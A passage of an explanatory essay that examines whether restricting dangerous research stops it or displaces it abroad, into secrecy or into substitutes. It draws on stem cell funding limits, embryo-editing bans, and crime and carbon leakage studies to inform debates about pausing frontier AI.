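# Does restricting dangerous research reduce it or displace it? The evidence and its lessons for frontier AI

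## What displacement means and how it can be measured

Governments restrict research when they judge that its results, or an accident during the work, could do serious harm. They have withheld public money from some experiments, made others a crime, and required licences to export certain goods or knowledge. Such rules have covered work on human embryos, dangerous pathogens, biological weapons and encryption, and more recently the chips used for AI. A restriction may stop the work. It may also move the work to another country or funder, drive it into secrecy, or change it into something the rule does not cover. People have long disagreed about how often each of these happens, and both sides tend to be more certain than their evidence justifies.

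US policy on gain-of-function research gives a recent example. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute is over those that could make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists spent two days in Reno, Nevada, going through a federal oversight policy due to take effect the following May. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that some of them worried the policy might push riskier research overseas. They know laboratories well and may be right, but they could not have seen this happen, because the policy was not yet in force. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025.

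Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, takes the other side. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he presented a ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, along with a prohibition on high-risk work in countries that lack adequate oversight, as a way to prevent such research. He gave no figure for how much work would stop.

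People also object that limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would only move the danger. Even some who want restraint raise this objection. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants the field to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

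### Outcomes and kinds of rule

Displacement is restricted activity that continues in another place, under another funder, in secret or in another form because of the restriction. A laboratory in Singapore that would have opened anyway therefore does not count as displacement, even if it opens the month after a US rule.

Relocation is displacement to another country, state, institution or funder. Concealment is continuing the activity but hiding it from the authorities. Substitution is switching to a different method or product that serves the same aim but falls outside the rule. Gillum and colleagues quote a participant who saw room for substitution in any fixed list of pathogens, since whatever is off the list becomes "automatically okay". The net reduction is the fall in restricted activity minus displacement.

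Delay is harder to classify as reduction or displacement. A team that waits three years for a moratorium to end and then runs the same experiment has neither given it up nor moved it elsewhere. A count of experiments will show a reduction over those three years but may show none over ten. The delay's value depends on what other people did in the meantime, such as developing a vaccine or a safer method.

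The kind of rule affects which of these outcomes is open to people. A funding restriction withholds public money from an activity but leaves it legal, so a team with a private donor can carry on in the same building. The US policy of July 2026 is a funding restriction. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy currently affects only federally supported research, and that a working group will explore what to do about private money. A conduct ban makes the activity illegal, whoever pays for it, so anyone determined to continue has to leave, hide or change the method.

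An export control requires a licence to send goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Studies of these controls should measure how much less the foreign buyer ends up with as a result. Displacement means that the buyer finds another seller, uses a middleman or makes the product domestically. In AI, the controls mostly concern compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI model.

### The leakage rate

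Let H be the fall in observed activity that a rule causes, R the part that reappears elsewhere, and C the part that continues in secret. Then

leakage rate = (R + C) / H

net reduction = H − R − C

If H = 100 projects, R = 30 and C = 10, leakage is 40% and the net reduction is 60 projects. The 30 projects abroad do not prove that the rule failed, because 60 projects have stopped altogether, but claiming a reduction of 100 would overstate the effect by 40.

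Climate economists use the same ratio for carbon leakage, the rise in emissions abroad that a climate policy at home causes. The German Science Media Center (2025), which briefs journalists, gives an example in which the EU saves 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and emissions in the rest of the world rise by 50 tonnes in direct response, a leakage rate of 50%. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, from the US research institute Resources for the Future, argues that an increase of 20 or 30 tons abroad makes a policy considerably less efficient but still leaves a significant environmental gain, which could be lost if debate focuses on the leaked tons and defeats the policy altogether.

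The formula excludes substitution because a substitute is a different activity with its own risk. The substitute may be much safer than the original, which is often what the regulator hoped for, or it may be just as dangerous, so it has to be counted separately.

Counting projects also treats them all as equally dangerous, but the ones that move may end up with people more likely to cause harm. Suppose each of the 100 projects had a risk of 1 before the restriction. If the 30 relocated projects are now twice as risky and the 10 hidden ones three times as risky, the remaining risk is 30 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 90. Total risk has fallen by only 10, even though there are 60 fewer projects.

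On this reckoning, a rule does harm when the leakage rate multiplied by the average relative risk of the displaced work exceeds 1. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9, so the rule still helps, barely. At 40% leakage, the rule breaks even if the displaced work becomes 2.5 times as risky; at 10% leakage, the work would have to become ten times as risky. A restriction therefore makes the world more dangerous only if leakage is high or the new place is far less safe than the old one. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues for such a difference in AI. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the firm Mechanize, he expects that if the leading companies paused, trailing companies would catch up and the industry would turn to riskier strategies. He does not quantify the difference, and risk weights of this sort are usually guesses.

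Leakage can exceed 100%. Suppose a rule ends 100 projects and a rival government responds by funding 120 extra projects. Leakage is then 120%, and the world has 20 more projects than it would have had without the rule. Carbon leakage can exceed 100% even when total output stays the same, for example, if a steel plant that ran on clean electricity closes and coal-fired plants abroad make the same steel.

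Leakage can also be negative, when restraint spreads. If other governments copy the rule or foreign funders lose interest, R drops below zero. With R = −20 and C = 5, leakage is −15% and the net reduction is 115, more than the fall in the restricted country itself. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a plan that counts on a similar effect. One company stops training more capable models and starts again if its pause does not lead others to pause. This condition limits the loss if R turns out to be positive.

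### Estimating what would have happened anyway

H is the difference between what happened and a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. The previous year's figure is a poor estimate because a growing field would have kept growing. Researchers usually use difference-in-differences instead, a method that compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted group. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Suppose a restricted country published 200 papers a year before the rule and 190 after it, while a similar country without the rule went from 200 to 240. The restricted country's output fell by 10 while the other country's rose by 40, so the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of 50 papers a year. Economists have used this method to study US limits on stem cell funding.

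Displacement distorts this calculation because it also changes the comparison group. If 15 of those 240 papers came from work that had left the restricted country, the comparison country would have published only 225 without them, and the method assumes the restricted country would have too. The true H is then 35 and R is 15, so leakage is 43% and the net reduction is 20, compared with the 50 that the simple comparison gave. Criminologists deal with this problem by watching three areas: the one where the police act, a ring around it where crime would most plausibly go, and a place far enough away to be unaffected. In a research field whose members all read the same journals, a comparison country that the restriction doesn't affect can be hard to find.

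Three mistakes account for many bad arguments about displacement, and a reader can spot them without a formal method. One is to count all growth abroad as relocation. If a country's output rises from 10 papers a year to 50 in the five years before a ban elsewhere, and then to 90 in the five years after it, the ban may have added nothing, because output was already growing just as fast.

A country's share of world output can mislead in another way, because the same drop can have very different causes. In the made-up figures below, the restricted country starts with half of the world's projects and ends with 40% in every case.

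| | Restricted country | Rest of the world | Total | Restricted country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Others grow, nothing stops | 100 | 150 | 250 | 40% |
| 20 projects relocate | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| 33 projects stop | 67 | 100 | 167 | 40% |

A headline about a country "losing its share" fits all three outcomes, including the one in which the rule had no effect at all.

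Researchers like to count papers because papers are public and carry dates and addresses, but a count misses work that is never published. A secret laboratory looks the same in the count as one that closed. Evidence about C tends to come from defectors, inspectors or archives, sometimes decades late. Milder forms of hiding also distort the count. Gillum and colleagues record that one participant in the Reno workshop expected lead scientists to "become wordsmiths" who describe their experiments so as to get around the policy. A search for the usual keywords would make this look like a decline in the research.

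### Benchmarks from crime and carbon

Criminologists have spent more than 30 years asking whether a crackdown on one street sends offenders to the next. The best-known answer is a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting or cameras that make a crime harder to commit in a given place. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, they began with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 gave some attention to displacement or diffusion and yielded 574 observations. Two reviewers independently assessed each observation, and 26% were recorded as "consistent with" displacement and 27% with diffusion. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement with the original gain, and where crime did move, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.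 Later reviews, including some of police operations in small areas, had similar findings, as did a controlled trial designed specifically to look for displacement.

The 26% is the share of observations in which any displacement appeared, however little. It is not a leakage rate, because it does not measure how much crime moved. The evaluators also looked mostly for crime that had shifted to nearby places, because that is the form people most readily recognise, so most of them would have missed a burglar who turned to fraud.

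Research on carbon leakage comes closer to measuring the quantity in the formula. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage rates for pairs of countries and manufacturing sectors by linking cuts in emissions at home to changes in emissions abroad. The median was about 3% and the average 14%, because most pairs leaked very little while a minority leaked a lot, among them small open economies and heavy emitters such as basic metals. Carbon taxes and emissions trading led to leakage by raising both the volume and the carbon intensity of imports, whereas support for cleaner technology tended to lower that intensity.

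Resources for the Future notes that forecasts of carbon leakage have usually run higher than later measurements. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, adds that modellers' estimates vary widely and are typically lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions or includes measures against leakage. Studies of schemes in operation found some leakage through electricity trade between US states and through investment that moved away from the European and Chinese schemes, but their results on trade in goods were mixed. The gap between forecast and measured leakage is a reason to discount forecasts of flight somewhat, including those from Reno, but not a strong one, because measures against leakage may have kept some of the measured rates low.

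If risky research leaked at the 14% average for carbon, displaced projects would have to become about seven times as dangerous for a rule to do net harm. At the 3% median, they would have to become about 33 times as dangerous. But research may well behave differently from burglary or steel. The harm from crime and carbon adds up, so stopping most burglaries or emissions prevents most of the damage, whereas a single research success may be enough to cause the harm. If one laboratory in thirty carries on and publishes the dangerous method, stopping the other 29 achieves little. Open-weight AI models are an extreme case. Their learned parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them, which means one release anywhere makes that level of capability available to people in countries whose own developers held back.

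The cost of moving differs too. Data and ideas cross borders for almost nothing, but moving a high-containment laboratory, an experienced team or a building full of AI chips is expensive. Scientists also depend more than steelmakers do on journals, funders and one another's good opinion, which gives restraint more ways to spread. An average over 574 observations, or over a whole manufacturing sector, smooths out unusual cases, but a contested line of research may involve a dozen groups worldwide, so one government's decision to fund the work can raise leakage from zero to more than 100%.

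## US limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research, 2001–2009

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues isolated human embryonic stem cells for the first time. These cells can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to study early development and to grow replacement tissue. Isolating the cells destroys an embryo, but they can then keep dividing into new stem cells for years, forming a cell line that laboratories can share.

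On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government could fund research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on lines made later. Under the terms set out in NIH (2001), derivation of the line, which begins with the destruction of the embryo, had to have started before 9 p.m. Eastern time that day. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and its donors had to have given informed consent without any financial inducement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government could not fund deriving or using lines from newly destroyed embryos, creating embryos for research, or cloning embryos. Companies, private donors and state governments could still pay for all of this work where state law allowed it. President Obama repealed the restriction in March 2009.

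Bush limited the funding on moral grounds. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), he explained that he wanted to avoid "crossing a fundamental moral line" by using taxpayers' money to encourage the destruction of more embryos. The case can therefore show how scientists respond when a government withdraws money, but not whether withdrawing it makes anyone safer. A laboratory that replaced its federal grant with a private donor's complied fully with the rule, so the switch was not a failure of the policy. In a dangerous line of research, the same switch would leave the danger where it was.

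Bush's policy was either a restriction or an expansion, depending on the comparison. Since 1995 a law called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment had barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos, and Thomson had relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In 2000 the Clinton administration decided that NIH could fund work on lines that others had derived without federal money. It invited proposals but made no grants before leaving office. Bush's policy was an expansion compared with what the government had funded until then, and by 2005 federal spending on human embryonic stem cells had reached about $24 million a year. It was a restriction compared with what scientists had expected under the Clinton guidelines, and researchers who studied its effects mostly had that comparison in mind.

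The policy was tighter in practice than it first sounded. Bush spoke of more than 60 existing lines, but *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* puts the number eligible at 21. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the early lines, which made those lines poor candidates for treating patients. A scientist with federal money for approved lines and private money for new ones had to run two physically separate laboratories.

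### An early shortfall and a recovery

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure how much the policy reduced American research. They began with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report had highlighted in June 2001, just before the policy. They counted the papers that cited these 16 in each year up to 2007, treating each citation as a sign that someone was building on the original work. They sorted the citing papers into American and foreign by the address of the reprint author, who handles correspondence about a paper.

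To allow for science growing faster outside the US, they repeated the count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. US scientists had pioneered it at about the same time as stem cell research, researchers abroad had taken it up at a similar rate, and Bush's policy did not affect it. Their estimate, a form of difference-in-differences, is how much worse the US did against the rest of the world in stem cells than in RNA interference.

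They concluded that US output was 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07. In 2007 alone it was 21% and no longer statistically significant. This is only weak evidence of a full recovery, because the standard error is consistent with anything from a shortfall of nearly half to a lead of about a fifth.

The recovery was uneven. Output at the top 25 US research universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then almost fully recovered. Output at other American institutions fell sooner and by more on average (46% against 33%), and only partly recovered. Output from purely American teams also fell more than output from teams with foreign co-authors, which dipped in 2001 and then showed no further effect. So for a scientist at a rich university, the policy mostly meant a delay of a few years while the university found donors and equipped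 a separate laboratory.

The timing makes it hard to blame all of the shortfall on the policy. Furman and colleagues estimate that projects take six months to a year to reach publication, so work on most papers published in 2001 must have begun before Bush announced the policy in August. They suggest that the disputed 2000 election and the new administration's hold on NIH proposals had already deterred scientists. But they also estimate a 36% shortfall in 1999, before the election. That shortfall is only weakly significant and shrinks to 11% in 2000, but it suggests that US output in this small field could vary considerably for reasons unrelated to Bush.

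The effect is smaller when the comparison is research on adult and animal stem cells. By that measure, the US shortfall was 36% in 2002–03 and had disappeared by 2004–07. Furman and colleagues prefer RNA interference as the comparison because a laboratory that lost its funding for embryonic cells could easily have switched to other stem cells. That concern is reasonable, but such switching would raise US output in the comparison field and make the shortfall look bigger. The shortfall was smaller, so Americans must have been losing ground in other stem cell research too. The policy may have discouraged stem cell research in general, but if something else caused the decline, the 35–40% estimate is too high.

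The estimate also doesn't separate a fall in American output from a rise abroad. Because of how the model is built, one term in the same regression mainly reflects foreign stem cell research relative to foreign work on RNA interference. In 2002–03 that term was 7% above its expected level, but the margin of error runs from 43% below that level to double it. The missing American papers may have been written in Israel and Britain instead, or not written at all.

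### Why a later study found no overall effect

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the policy had no significant aggregate effect on American research. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed articles, and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by the end of 2010. The US share was 34%, compared with 34% for RNA interference and 31% for other stem cell research. They argue that if the policy had held Americans back, the US share of the restricted field should have been lower than its share of the others.

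Much of the disagreement comes from the period each team studied. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so the shortfall was deepest when few researchers were publishing. Suppose Americans wrote 14 of those 42 papers and would have written 34 without the policy, a loss of 59%. The 20 missing papers would be about 3% of the roughly 630 that Americans had published by 2010, too few to show up in a total for the decade. Vakili and colleagues do describe an early lag in US output.

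The teams also counted different things. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, trace an earlier dispute to the same cause. US performance declined under Bush if the field is defined as every paper that cites Thomson's, but the US held its position if the field is defined as papers whose authors derived or used the cells. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, favour the second definition and reported that the US contribution remained high and unchanged over the decade.

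Moon and Cho's figures, from a keyword search that found 993 papers, show how much the definition matters. The US share of embryonic stem cell research rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 30% in 2002–05, while its share of RNA interference research fell from 47% to 39%. A simple difference-in-differences on these shares would imply that the restriction *raised* the US share by about 16 percentage points. That is hard to believe, and it rests on a starting point of 14 American papers. But Furman and colleagues used the same comparison field and found a large effect in the other direction. An early dip followed by a recovery is credible because both Furman's and Vakili's teams found it, but the figure of 35–40% deserves much less confidence.

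### Deriving new lines

Any lasting reduction from the policy should have been in the derivation of new cell lines. Federal grants could not pay for derivation even before 2001, so the policy discouraged it indirectly. Laboratories that depended on federal money had little use for new lines, so scientists had less reason to make them.

Moon and Cho sorted the papers in their study into three groups: deriving stem cell lines, turning stem cells into other cell types, and medical applications. The US share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–05, then recovered to 27% in 2006–08. Between the first two periods, the US share rose in the other two groups, while China, South Korea and the UK increased their shares of derivation papers. At first glance, derivation, which the policy discouraged, seems to have moved abroad.

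These percentages are based on small numbers of papers. Americans published two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third. Their output more than doubled in the second period, but their share fell because other countries' output grew faster. If the US had kept its earlier share of 25%, it would have published about nine papers in 2002–05, or about four more than it did. Vakili and colleagues add that derivation made up less than a tenth of the field, so even a real loss there would barely change the total.

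Moon and Cho also found that 26 of the 37 American derivation papers (70%) had foreign co-authors, compared with 37% of papers on turning stem cells into other cell types and 23% of those on RNA interference. From 2002 to 2005, only one American derivation paper had no foreign co-author. They infer that US scientists used partners abroad to continue work they could not easily fund at home. That may be right, but some partnerships existed before the policy. Both American derivation papers from before 2002 had foreign co-authors, as did 10 of the 14 American papers on embryonic stem cells generally, and Thomson had long worked with colleagues in Israel. These existing partnerships may still have helped Americans get round the policy.

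### Who paid instead

State governments replaced some of the federal money. Vakili and colleagues divided the states into five that began funding embryonic stem cell research in 2005–06 (California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey), two that began in 2007–08 (Maryland and New York) and the rest, which never did. Publication trends were similar in all three groups until about 2007. After that, publications rose in the early-funding states and declined in the states that never funded the research, while the late funders fell behind and then recovered. California accounted for 30% of US papers and Massachusetts for 12%. Vakili and colleagues acknowledge that states with strong laboratories were more likely to offer money, so funding may not explain the whole gap. Still, the groups diverged only after state funding began, which suggests that it made some difference.

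Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007, while NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 fiscal year. But much of the state money arrived slowly. Furman and colleagues point out that no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, and that by 2007 states had awarded only a limited fraction of the approved money as grants. State money therefore cannot explain a recovery that began in 2004.

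Private money better explains the early years. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public spending in the years after the announcement, though nobody kept good records. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Few universities could have done the same, which fits the weaker recovery elsewhere.

The restriction lasted less than eight years, but it helped create a replacement funder that was still operating 17 years after the repeal. California voters approved the state's stem cell programme in 2004, and its agency now covers gene therapy as well as stem cells. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) describes the agency's board turning down a $12 million trial of a treatment for babies in the womb.

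Scientists could also move to companies. Moon and Cho report the policy scholar Aaron Levine's argument that the US had published less than expected partly because scientists had moved to the private sector, where they have less incentive to publish. Unpublished company research would be legal but missing from every count of papers, so all these studies could overstate the fall in research. The amount of such research is unknown. However, one company, Geron, was among the American organisations that contributed most to the later papers in Furman and colleagues' data.

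Vakili and colleagues quote a study by Dominique McMahon, who interviewed people in China, India and Brazil. Several of them described regenerative medicine as a strategic field to enter because the US and some other countries were reluctant to pursue it. The interviews are direct evidence of a motive for leakage, but weak evidence of how much occurred. From 1999 to 2010, China produced only 6% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 11% of those on other stem cells.

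### Bans compared with funding limits

Some countries went further than the US and prohibited some or all of the research. Vakili and colleagues classified ten countries as constrained, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, and 34 as permissive, including the UK, China, Israel and South Korea. They treated the US separately.

| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
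|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries had 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, about 60% less than the 28% they would have had if they had done as well in that field as in other stem cell research. The US, which restricted only funding, had a slightly larger share of embryonic stem cell research than of other stem cell research. This suggests that a ban on conducting research reduces it at home far more than a funding restriction does. That is plausible because a ban also shuts out private donors and state agencies, which funded the research in the US.

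The categories are rough. Vakili and colleagues say that constrained countries typically made the research illegal, but Germany allowed work on existing lines and banned only the making of new ones. Japan is harder to classify, since both Furman's team and Moon and Cho count it among the more permissive countries. Moving Japan to the permissive group makes little difference to the main result. The remaining constrained countries had about 7% of embryonic stem cell papers and 19% of the other papers, so their share was still roughly 60% lower in embryonic stem cell research. But the permissive countries' advantage drops from 11 percentage points to six.

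The evidence has other limits. Countries where voters support a ban may have fewer scientists who want to do the work anyway, which would make the law's effect look larger than it is. Israel's 4% share, against 1% in other stem cell research, is partly due to a head start, as scientists there had written four of the 16 founding papers that Furman and colleagues used. The US also has unusually rich universities and donors. In a country without them, a funding restriction might work almost like a ban, as the experience of less wealthy American universities suggests.

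These shares alone cannot show whether the world did less of this research. The table below shows two extreme possibilities, treating each paper as if it belonged to a single country.

| | Constrained countries | Everyone else | World total | Constrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 203 | 1,644 | 1,847 | 11% |
| Without the limits, if all the missing work had moved | 517 | 1,330 | 1,847 | 28% |
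| Without the limits, if all the missing work had stopped | 639 | 1,644 | 2,283 | 28% |

The limits may have moved 314 papers to other countries and prevented none, a leakage rate of 100%, or they may have prevented 436 papers and moved none, a leakage rate of zero. Both possibilities fit the published shares equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing how many papers the world would have produced without any restrictions, and the field was too new for anyone to make a good estimate.

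The same problem affects the apparently strong evidence that Americans sought out partners in permissive countries. Vakili and colleagues found that US scientists collaborated on embryonic stem cell research with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained countries, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. But permissive countries also published 4.9 times as many embryonic stem cell papers as constrained countries, and about 1.5 times as many papers in the other fields. The collaboration ratios would have been similar if Americans had picked partners at random from the scientists publishing in each field.

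### New limits in 2026

The US tightened its rules again in January 2026, when NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions. Tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths remains eligible, according to UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy*. HHS (2026), the health department that includes NIH, applied the restriction to all its agencies, citing the "sanctity of human life" and the modernisation of science.

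The day after its fetal tissue decision, NIH (2026) also stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry, the list of lines that scientists may use with its money, and asked for public comment on whether other methods could replace them. This is much milder than Bush's policy, because the 503 lines already on the list remain eligible. NIH's stated reason is that demand has faded. It had approved no new line since December 2023, and its support for embryonic stem cell research had levelled off since 2019, while support for induced pluripotent stem cells kept growing. Scientists make these without embryos, by reprogramming adult cells to behave like embryonic ones. Much of this shift took place while federal money for embryonic lines was available, so later studies of the pause will have to separate its effect from a change that was already under way.

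The International Society for Stem Cell Research has asked NIH to lift the pause. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, the society argues that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already cannot pay for derivation. This may be slightly overstated, since scientists have less reason to derive a new line if NIH-funded laboratories cannot use it. The drop in the US share of derivation papers after 2001 is consistent with such an effect, though it amounts to about four papers.

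## National bans on editing embryos for pregnancy

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm cell or embryo and using it to start a pregnancy. The child carries the change in most or all cells and may pass it on to descendants. Ordinary gene therapy alters only some of a patient's body cells, so the patient's children do not inherit any mistakes. Scientists also edit embryos that they never implant, and many countries that ban heritable editing have no rule against this research.

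The fullest count of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but only 23 prohibit editing in the laboratory. No country explicitly permits edited pregnancies, and the other 31 have unclear rules or none. Five of the 75 allow possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. The count includes guidelines and treaties as well as laws, so a country can be among the 75 without penalizing violations.

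Two countries have since changed their rules. Japan's parliament passed a law against gene-edited babies in July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News's *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Japan already had guidelines against them, so the law may strengthen a prohibition that the count included. South Africa's national research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A public consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

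The US bans pregnancies from edited embryos indirectly. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its yearly spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal to implant an edited embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that nobody can legally proceed without the FDA's permission, so the clause works as a ban. It therefore also binds private companies, unlike the limits on stem cell funding. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. The House bill for fiscal 2027 includes it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

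### He Jiankui's secret experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He intended to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Another woman gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

The review *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that Chinese guidelines at the time prohibited research on heritable editing for reproduction. The guidelines set no criminal penalty. He Jiankui's experiment also broke a rule that barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Official investigators found that his team had forged an ethics certificate and sent other people to take blood tests in place of the prospective fathers, the state news agency Xinhua reported. His university, where he was on unpaid leave, said it had not known about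 the experiment.

Some scientists abroad did know. The Associated Press later reported that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved, but did not make the news public. Stephen Quake of Stanford, He Jiankui's former supervisor, also knew of He's plans. Stanford investigated and concluded that its researchers had not taken part and had raised concerns with He Jiankui. The professional norm led these colleagues to object but not to report him.

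He Jiankui's secret trial became public largely because he wanted credit. He had listed it in a public Chinese registry in November, briefed the Associated Press and recorded videos for YouTube. A reporter at MIT Technology Review found the registry entry and published the story on 25 November, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. Someone who edited embryos for a private client and wanted no publicity would leave fewer traces.

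In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and two colleagues to lighter sentences for illegal medical practice, a general offence that did not mention editing. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has carried a sentence of up to seven years in the most serious cases. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui has returned to gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

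In this case a determined scientist hid his work from his own government, whereas the Soviet state hid its own weapons programme. A guideline without a penalty did not stop him. The case is weaker evidence about the criminal ban that replaced the guideline, because nobody is known to have broken that ban.

### Treatment and companies that look abroad

The best-known case of relocation involves mitochondrial replacement, which swaps DNA instead of editing it. A Jordanian woman had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, caused by a mutation in her mitochondria. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own. John Zhang of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York moved the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

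Zhang's team made the embryo in New York and implanted it in Mexico, where, he told New Scientist, "there are no rules". Relocation was easy because only the last step moved. The clinic needed a partner abroad and a patient willing to travel. The baby's date of birth means the transfer took place in 2015, before Congress first passed its spending clause, so Zhang was avoiding the FDA's older requirement for approval. In 2017 the agency told him to stop marketing the technique.

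*Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024) cites similar work at a clinic in Ukraine that has advertised having patients from the US, Israel and Spain. It also describes South Korean scientists who responded to strict embryo rules at home by working abroad, including in Oregon on repairing genes in embryos. That was laboratory work, which is easier to move because journals will publish it.

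No company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, at home or abroad. NPR (2025) reported that Cathy Tie's Manhattan Genomics, then called Manhattan Project, was the first to publicly announce plans for edited babies. It had closed by March 2026 after the founders fell out. In *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, Tie's co-founder told WIRED that they disagreed partly over a separate Cayman Islands company with the same name. Companies register in the Cayman Islands for many reasons, and nobody has reported any editing there, so the registration does not show that anyone planned to relocate the work.

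Bootstrap Bio, in California, considered trials of gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. It ran out of money and closed in late 2025. *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) of a Financial Times article, notes that neither company had announced a scientific breakthrough. Bootstrap's founder, Chase Denecke, expected the first customers to be couples travelling to countries with permissive fertility rules.

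Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Katherine Long of the Wall Street Journal said the company was exploring research abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Executives had said in private that they had found an interested couple. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until preclinical research showed the method was safe. Long described embryo editing as legal in the Emirates, but Baylis and colleagues found no country that explicitly permits pregnancies with edited embryos. The plan may therefore depend on an exception, a gap in the law, or rules that treat research differently from reproduction.

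Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, promised to operate "exclusively in the United States". Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its technology on cells in September 2026. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Tie has pointed to state "right to try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. These laws might offer the company a way around the ban without leaving the country.

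These companies have raised money, looked at foreign jurisdictions and done some laboratory work. Their plans are good evidence that the US ban hinders them, but the plans count toward the leakage rate only if someone carries them out.

### How many researchers move, and how scandals travel

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt looked for relocation in a much larger group of more than 100,000 researchers. They tracked the researchers' moves between jobs using the author addresses on about 120,000 genetic engineering papers from 2002 to 2021. They also scored the strictness of gene-editing rules in 39 countries and asked whether researchers became more likely to move to permissive countries after 2012, when scientists introduced CRISPR, a much cheaper and more precise editing tool.

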